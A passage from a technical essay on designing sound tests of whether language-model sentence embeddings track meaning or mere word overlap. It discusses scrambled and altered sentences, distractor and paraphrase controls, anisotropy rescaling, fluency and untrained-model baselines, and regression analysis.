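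A strong response to a scrambled sentence doesn't mean that readers treat it as equivalent to the original. Grammatical nonsense drew nearly the full response although its meaning was entirely different. Readers also noticed the scrambling. Mollica and colleagues found that readers rated sentences with seven swaps more than four points lower than intact ones on a seven-point scale of naturalness.

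### Comparing people with models

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, compared sentence vectors from the language model GPT2-xl with the brain responses of ten people who had read 627 intact sentences in a scanner. Using 80% of the sentences, they fitted a linear map from the vectors to the responses in each small region of the language areas. They then correlated the map's predictions for the other 20% with the actual responses. They estimated that even an ideal model would reach a correlation of only about 0.32, because scans are noisy.

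They then altered the model's input sentences by reordering the words in seven ways, deleting different classes of words in five, and replacing the whole sentence in four, for example with a paraphrase or a sentence on another topic. One original sentence was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". Keeping only its nouns and pronoun left "it beekeeper's interest plants pollen", while keeping only the function words left "in every to that".

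Content words accounted for most of the model's ability to predict the brain responses, and word order and function words accounted for much less. To check that this wasn't an artifact of fitting the map to intact sentences and testing it on altered ones, the researchers also fitted it to sentences altered in the same way, and the pattern stayed the same. It also held whether or not the model received the preceding sentences of the passage.

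This similarity between the model and the brain is real but broad. The sentences cover many topics, and words such as "beekeeper" and "pollen" are enough to tell the topics apart. None of the alterations deliberately swapped roles or negated a sentence. Roles would hardly affect the result anyway, as in Wu and Khosla's comparisons between models, because most of the sentences are unrelated to each other.

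The people in this experiment also never saw an altered sentence. The other two brain studies showed people altered sentences but didn't compare the responses with a model's vectors, so none of the three can show that people and models handle the *same* altered sentence alike. The closest evidence is behavioral. People did much better than BERT on the HANS sentences, where the words suggest the wrong answer. People also rely heavily on word meanings, but in these cases they could use the grammar to override them.

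## Controls that a sound test needs

A sound test varies shared wording and shared meaning separately. The set below does this for one original sentence, and a real test would repeat it for hundreds.

| Role | Sentence | Meaning kept? | Words shared | Bag-of-words cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The cook is serving delicious soup to a hungry guest | | 10 | 1 |
| Altered version | The cook is serving soup to a guest | Mostly | 8 | 0.894 |
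| Near-copy distractor | The cook is delicious to a hungry guest | No | 8 | 0.894 |
| Paraphrase | The chef brings a famished diner some tasty broth | Yes | 2 | 0.211 |
| Unrelated sentence | The train left a quiet country station before sunrise | No | 2 | 0.211 |

The altered version and the distractor each omit two words from the original, so they match in length, word overlap and number of edits. The paraphrase and the unrelated sentence each have nine words and share only "the" and "a" with the original. An encoder that represents meaning should tell the altered version from the distractor and the paraphrase from the unrelated sentence, while one that counts words can't do either.

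Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used the same design for single words. They measured how similarly the units inside nine language models responded to the same word in one sense, the same word in two senses, two synonyms, and two unrelated words. In terms of the sentences above, their summary measure is

$$R=\frac{\text{distractor}-\text{paraphrase}}{\text{altered version}-\text{unrelated}}$$

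where each name stands for an average similarity to the original. Suppose shared wording adds *W* to the similarity and shared meaning adds *E*, whatever else the pair shares. Then *R* = (*W* − *E*)/(*W* + *E*), which is 1 if only wording counts, 0 if both count equally and −1 if only meaning counts. In GPT-2, *R* fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so the share due to wording, *W*/(*W* + *E*), fell from 87% to about 65%. It stayed above half in every layer of every model they tested.

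### Why a score needs unrelated pairs

Many models place all sentences close together, a property called *anisotropy*. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found that two random sentences in GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.996. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports averages for one collection of comments of 0.924 in DeBERTa, 0.520 in BGE and 0.111 in mpnet. A cosine of 0.90 would be slightly below average for two unrelated comments in DeBERTa but very high in mpnet.

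If *s* is a pair's similarity and *u* is the average for unrelated pairs, the rescaled score is

$$r=\frac{s-u}{1-u}$$

A score of 0 means that the pair is as similar as two unrelated sentences, and 1 means that the vectors point the same way. A raw similarity of 0.95 becomes a score of 0.5 when *u*, the similarity of unrelated sentences, is 0.90, and a score of 0.94 when *u* is 0.20.

The formula is exact under a simple assumption. Suppose each sentence's vector has length one and combines a part *k* that all sentences share with a part *w* of its own, where *k* and *w* have length one and stand at right angles:

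$$v_i=\sqrt{u}\,k+\sqrt{1-u}\,w_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos(v_1,v_2)=u+(1-u)\cos(w_1,w_2)$$

Solving for the last cosine gives *r*, so rescaling removes the shared part and leaves the similarity of the rest.

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced this correction for its own measure, setting *u* to the average score of a million random pairs of web sentences. However, the right *u* depends on the texts. *RECOM* (2026) used the measure to score answers to questions from Reddit. Raw scores ran from 85.3% to 86.6%, but random pairings scored 84.2%. Rescaling with the standard baseline gave 19.8% to 26.6%, with random pairings at 13.8% instead of zero, presumably because that baseline comes from a different kind of text. With 84.2% as *u*, the scores would be 7% to 15%.

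A rescaled score can also be negative. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts are less alike than those of random words, with an average cosine of 0.95 in a model where two random words average 0.99. When *u* is this close to 1, small errors in it change the score a lot. A pair with a cosine of 0.998 scores 0.5 if *u* is 0.996 but 0.33 if *u* is 0.997, so estimating *u* requires many unrelated pairs.

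These pairs should also match the test pairs in length. In DeBERTa, random pairs of comments have an average similarity of 0.879 when both have fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both have more than 120. Cutting the same comments to 10 words instead of 150 lowered their average similarity from 0.968 to 0.904, so differences in subject matter don't explain the effect. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that repeating the text of "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" raised their cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.42, although repetition adds no content.

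The easiest way to match length and everything else is to shuffle the partners, comparing each original with the altered version of a *different* sentence. Suppose deletion pairs average 0.95 with a *u* of 0.90, and scrambled pairs average 0.90 with a *u* of 0.80. Scrambling appears more damaging on the raw scores, but both rescaled scores are 0.5. If scrambling shifts all vectors in one direction, it also shifts those in the shuffled pairs. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used mismatched partners as a check and found that its similarity measure fell to about zero, as expected.

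### When a few dimensions decide the cosine

Rescaling with a single *u* keeps pairs in the same order, so it can't help if the cosine depends on the wrong dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared token vectors in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five of the 768 dimensions dominated the cosine. When they removed a single dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. But the dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions when set to zero one at a time.

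The dominant dimensions also correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Deleting a word changes the position of every later word, and shuffling may move or remove the full stop, so the cosine could fall for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend *standardization*, which rescales each dimension and which Denning and colleagues also used. Parupudi instead removed the ten directions in which the vectors varied most. Among nine encoders with a dominant dimension, this raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the datasets' labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely helped. Among ten encoders without a dominant dimension, removing the leading directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. A careful researcher therefore reports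 results with and without the correction.

Contrastive training usually spreads vectors out because it pushes negative examples apart, as Gao and colleagues explain. But the type of training doesn't reliably predict whether one dimension will dominate. In Parupudi's comparison, E5-Mistral had a dominant dimension despite contrastive training, while multilingual BERT had none even though it wasn't trained contrastively. Researchers therefore have to measure each model, for instance by calculating the share of total variance in its most variable dimension, which was 41% in GPT-2.

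A low *u* doesn't rule the problem out either. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that subtracting the average vector brings the average random cosine close to zero whatever the shape of the data. If half of all sentences have the value 10 in one dimension, the other half have −10, and all other values are small, the average cosine is near zero, but nearly every individual cosine is close to 1 or −1 and depends on that one dimension.

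### Checking the edits

People have to judge whether each edit kept the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes a workable procedure in which ten judges saw each original and altered text side by side in random order and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer, so an average rating is safer than one person's yes or no. The researchers asked separately whether a text looked computer-altered, a useful measure of fluency. For deletions, it also helps to ask whether the original entails the altered version.

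Content words, function words and negations need separate conditions. The running sentence has six content words and four function words ("the", "is", "to" and "a"). Of the 45 ways to delete two words, 15 remove only content words, 6 remove only function words and 24 remove one of each, so an average over random deletions mostly reflects mixed pairs. *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (2023) found that models trained on paraphrase and inference gave nouns, verbs and adjectives more importance than determiners, conjunctions and prepositions.

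Sentence length affects both *u* and word overlap. Deleting two words leaves 80% of a ten-word sentence but 92% of a 25-word one. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), pairs of English sentences averaging 23.4 words had over 91% of their words in common, while pairs of five-word sentences had a little over 60%, and cosine similarity rose with overlap. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with copies containing harmless noise and found that its method separated the two less well as sentences got longer. Results should therefore be broken down by sentence length and number of edits.

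Each random edit is one draw, so a test needs several random seeds. More draws from the same sentence add less information than new sentences do. With *m* draws from each of *n* originals and a correlation of ρ between draws from the same original, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 sentences get ten random draws each, and results from the same sentence have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 182. When a sentence is short enough to have only 45 possible deletions, a researcher can test them all instead of sampling.

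Random reordering can also return the words to their original positions. The chance is 1/2 for two chosen words and 1/6 for three. Reordering 20% of a ten-word sentence involves only two words, so half of the shuffled sentences may be unchanged. If the sentences that did change have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to their originals, including the unchanged copies raises the average to 0.95. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by requiring every word to leave its original position. For three chosen words, two of the six orders meet that requirement. Even then, swapping repeated words can leave a sentence unchanged, as with the two copies of "a" in "A man is singing a song". The simplest check is to compare each finished sentence with the original and discard exact matches.

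### Checking the mask

A mask is informative only if the model has learned what it stands for. The tokenizer should turn the mask into a single token that occurred in training, and the model should be able to fill an easy gap. For example, it should fill the gap in "The cook is serving delicious [MASK] to a hungry guest" with a food. If the model fails this check, the masking condition measures its reaction to odd text.

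Masking also needs comparison with other ways of removing the *same* words:

| Operation | Result | Bag-of-words cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The cook is serving soup to a guest | 0.894 |
| Random word | The cook is serving Tuesday soup to a purple guest | 0.800 |
| Masking | The cook is serving [MASK] soup to a [MASK] guest | 0.730 |

Replacing a word with a random one keeps the later words in position, as masking does, but adds false information. The last column gives the order we would expect from word counting alone, so only departures from that order are evidence about the model.

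Models react differently to these operations. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) trained classifiers with ten random seeds and removed random tokens in five ways. The classifiers were most robust to replacing tokens with the mask token and to blocking attention to them. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate when the removed tokens' embeddings were set to zero than when those tokens were masked, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with blocked attention. Part of deletion's effect probably comes from changing the positions of the remaining tokens. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) likewise found that deleting function words hurt models more than blocking attention to them.

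The number of edits matters too. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting a single token lowered classifiers' accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points, so one unnatural gap seems to do little harm. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that masking more tokens moves a text's vectors farther from those of ordinary text. In its sample of long Wikipedia comments, the classifier changed its answer only after an average of 69.6% of tokens were masked. With that much masked, the changed answer may reflect the strange input more than the missing words.

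### Baselines without any understanding

Researchers should run the whole test on a bag-of-words encoder as well as on the model. They should also test a version of the encoder that weights words by rarity, because an encoder that gives "soup" more weight than "hungry" will place the distractor farther away without representing who serves what.

An untrained model with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of a result comes from the network's design. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used this control when looking for interpretable dimensions in three models. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and their untrained copies 0.60 to 0.68, where chance is 0.50. The researchers attribute the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that remain after passing through a random network. *No Training Required* (2019) passes trained word vectors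 through random networks to isolate the word vectors' contribution. In a scrambling test, an untrained network may well react to word order because its input vectors include positions, so only the trained model's additional sensitivity counts as learned.

The trained model's input embeddings are another useful baseline. Ait Hou and Hwa reason that if *R* is higher inside the network than in its input embeddings, the network has not simply inherited its reliance on word form. They conclude that the reliance isn't merely inherited. But the embeddings scored 0.71 to 0.88 across models, and GPT-2's values inside the network, from 0.74 down to 0.29, are mostly below that range. By their rule, these figures are compatible with an inherited effect that the network gradually reduces.

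### Spotting bad English

Destructive edits often leave worse English than harmless ones. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scrambling inevitably disrupts well-formedness along with word order. In the set above, a language model that never saw the original would assign a higher probability to "The cook is serving soup to a guest" than to "The cook is delicious to a hungry guest". A test therefore needs a *fluency baseline*, which scores each candidate without the original, picks the more probable one, and counts how often that choice is right.

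A text-only baseline exposed a flaw in a family of image-text benchmarks that asked models to choose between an image's correct caption and a wrong one, often made by swapping or shuffling words, as in "The grass is eating the horse". In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran two models that saw only the captions, one rating plausibility and the other grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Training CLIP on edited captions had seemed to raise scores by more than ten points in 11 of 16 comparisons. On their new benchmark, no gain exceeded ten points, so CLIP had partly learned to spot bad captions.

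For that benchmark, a language model wrote fluent wrong captions and people removed any that still fitted the image. The researchers then balanced the remaining examples. If the correct caption in one example scored 0.2 higher on plausibility and 0.1 higher on grammar, they kept that example only if the wrong caption in another scored higher by about the same margins. This brought both text-only models down to chance. The researchers left out shuffled captions, which are rarely fluent, and negated ones, which can be identified by the word "not".

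Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found that other text-only models could still solve this benchmark. A captioning model run without the images averaged 82.4%, against 72.9% for a standard CLIP model. The grammar model used for balancing scored about 53%, but two related models scored 68% and a larger language model scored 80%. Caption length was also a clue. When the wrong caption had an added word or phrase, choosing the caption with the higher total probability, which favors shorter text, was right more than 90% of the time. So balancing against one model isn't enough. Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing right and wrong captions from the same source and making models match several captions to several images at once.

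For sentences, the same idea means using every candidate twice, once as the right answer and once as the wrong one:

| Original | The cook is serving soup to a guest | The guest is serving soup to a cook |
|---|---|---|
| The cook is serving delicious soup to a hungry guest | Right | Wrong |
| The guest is serving delicious soup to a hungry cook | Wrong | Right |

All four bag-of-words cosines are 0.894, so word overlap doesn't favor either candidate. A rule that judges only the candidates' grammar, plausibility or length picks the same candidate both times and gets exactly one right. A model passes if it gets both right. It could still pass by relying on which noun comes first, so some items should use the passive, as in "A guest is being served soup by the cook".

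### More than one vector, and both sentences together

Results from one layer and one pooling rule apply only to that combination. Wu and Khosla found that scrambled sentences did nearly as well as intact ones in the first layer, then fell further behind through the middle of the network. Rizwan and colleagues found that models usually did best on general embedding tasks in one of the last few layers, but not always the very last. A reasonable minimum is to test an early, a middle and a late layer, each with both averaged vectors and the last token's vector, and each combination needs its own *u*.

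Reporting only the best of many combinations of settings makes a model look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the combination on a development set and reporting its results on other sentences. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) found that choosing the layer on development data changed the final score of a classifier trained on hidden states by 0.001 on average and 0.011 at most.

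Deng's score is the *AUC*, the probability that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings. For instance, if harmless edits score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60 and destructive edits score 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, the harmless edit scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Adding a constant to every cosine doesn't change the AUC, so it needs no correction for a uniform *u*.

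The study used pairs from PAWS in which paraphrases and non-paraphrases had nearly equal word overlap, and overlap alone scored 0.47 to 0.55. Most dedicated embedding models scored only 0.55 to 0.65. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models with at least 1.5 billion parameters did much better when they read both sentences in one input, with a simple classifier on the last token's hidden state scoring 0.90 to 0.96. When the second sentence was replaced with one from another pair, the score fell to about chance, so the classifier was using the relation between the sentences. The gap between reading the sentences together and reading them separately remained when Deng replaced content words with made-up ones, which removes most of the clues that plausibility gives.

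Deng's linear classifier is a weak control because it received the two sentence vectors side by side. Such a classifier can only add a score for one vector to a score for the other, and that sum can't express whether the vectors match. Its near-chance result is therefore weak evidence for Deng's conclusion that the vectors don't make sameness of meaning accessible. A classifier given the vectors' products and differences is a fairer control, and it also reached only 0.51 to 0.62 on most models. A model that fails with separate vectors can still distinguish the sentences when it processes them together, but three of the six rerankers that Deng tested, which score pairs jointly, stayed between 0.54 and 0.64.

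### Separating overlap from meaning by regression

Real pairs don't all fit neatly into four boxes, but a regression can estimate the effect of wording at a fixed level of meaning, and the reverse:

$$r=b_0+b_1\,O+b_2\,E+\text{error}$$

Here *r* is the rescaled similarity, *O* is the measured overlap and *E* is the human rating of equivalence, from 0 to 1. The numbers below are **invented** and stand for averages over many originals.

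| Pair (invented data) | Overlap *O* | Rated equivalence *E* | Rescaled similarity *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered version | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Near-copy distractor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Paraphrase | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Overlap and equivalence are uncorrelated across the four rows, so each coefficient is the difference in average score between the high and low rows, divided by the gap between the high and low values. The high-overlap rows average 0.62 and the low-overlap rows 0.20, so *b*₁ = 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. The high-equivalence rows average 0.61 and the low-equivalence rows 0.21, so *b*₂ = 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. Moving from low to high raises this imaginary model's score by 0.42 for overlap and 0.40 for equivalence, so wording and meaning affect the score about equally.

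Without the distractor and the paraphrase, only two rows remain, and overlap and equivalence rise together. Overlap alone then fits the data perfectly with a slope of 1.17, as does equivalence alone with a slope of 1.03, so no statistical method can choose between the two.

The choice of overlap measure also affects the result. Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints*, correlated embedding distances with several string measures on a standard similarity dataset. The correlation with distance based on shared words was 0.68 for averaged word vectors, 0.61 for MiniLM and 0.56 for a Qwen embedding model. With distance based on shared runs of characters, it rose to 0.76 for MiniLM and 0.72 for Qwen. A regression that controls only for shared whole words could therefore count some similarity in spelling as similarity in meaning. These correlations alone don't show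 that the models rely on wording, because sentences in such datasets that share words also tend to share meaning.

Noisy human ratings bias the result the other way. If random disagreement accounts for 30% of the variance in the ratings, the expected *b*₂ in the invented example shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35, and the model seems to rely more on wording than it actually does. Using more judges per pair reduces this error.

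A full regression would also include length, fluency, word frequency and a separate baseline for each original sentence. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) shows that frequency can matter. In its regression on 2,713 pairs of words used in different meanings, having the same form raised the cosine by 0.045 and each doubling of frequency lowered it by 0.013, so four doublings more than cancel the effect of a shared form. An interaction term (*O* × *E*) would show whether shared meaning counts for more when the wording also matches.

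### What each pattern of results allows

The table assumes matched edits, human labels and rescaled scores. "Harmless" and "destructive" refer to the human labels.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Altered version and distractor score alike, well above the paraphrase, which scores like an unrelated sentence | The vector behaves like a word count, with no sign of meaning |
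| Altered version scores above the distractor, but the distractor scores above the paraphrase | The vector may register meaning, but wording weighs more |
| Altered version and paraphrase both score above the distractor, and the baselines fail | Meaning outweighs wording for this kind of edit |
| All four kinds of pair score alike | The vector separates nothing, so try other layers and pooling rules before judging the model |
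| Harmless edits lower the score as much as destructive ones | The vector is sensitive to form, with no evidence that it tracks meaning |
| Scrambled copies score low, but role swaps score as high as harmless reorderings | The vector registers disorder, with no evidence that it registers roles |
| The model separates harmless from destructive edits, but so does the fluency baseline | The model may only be detecting bad English |
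| An untrained copy of the model gives the same pattern | Architecture or shared input words can explain the result without learning |
| Masked copies score far below copies with the same words deleted | The mask token itself may be responsible, especially if the model never learned it |
| Separate vectors fail, but the model succeeds when it reads both sentences together | The model can make the distinction, but the similarity of its vectors doesn't show it |
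| The pattern changes with the layer or pooling rule | The conclusion holds only for the combinations that show it |
| Answers stay the same after harmless edits and change correctly after fluent destructive ones | The model uses the tested distinction in that task |
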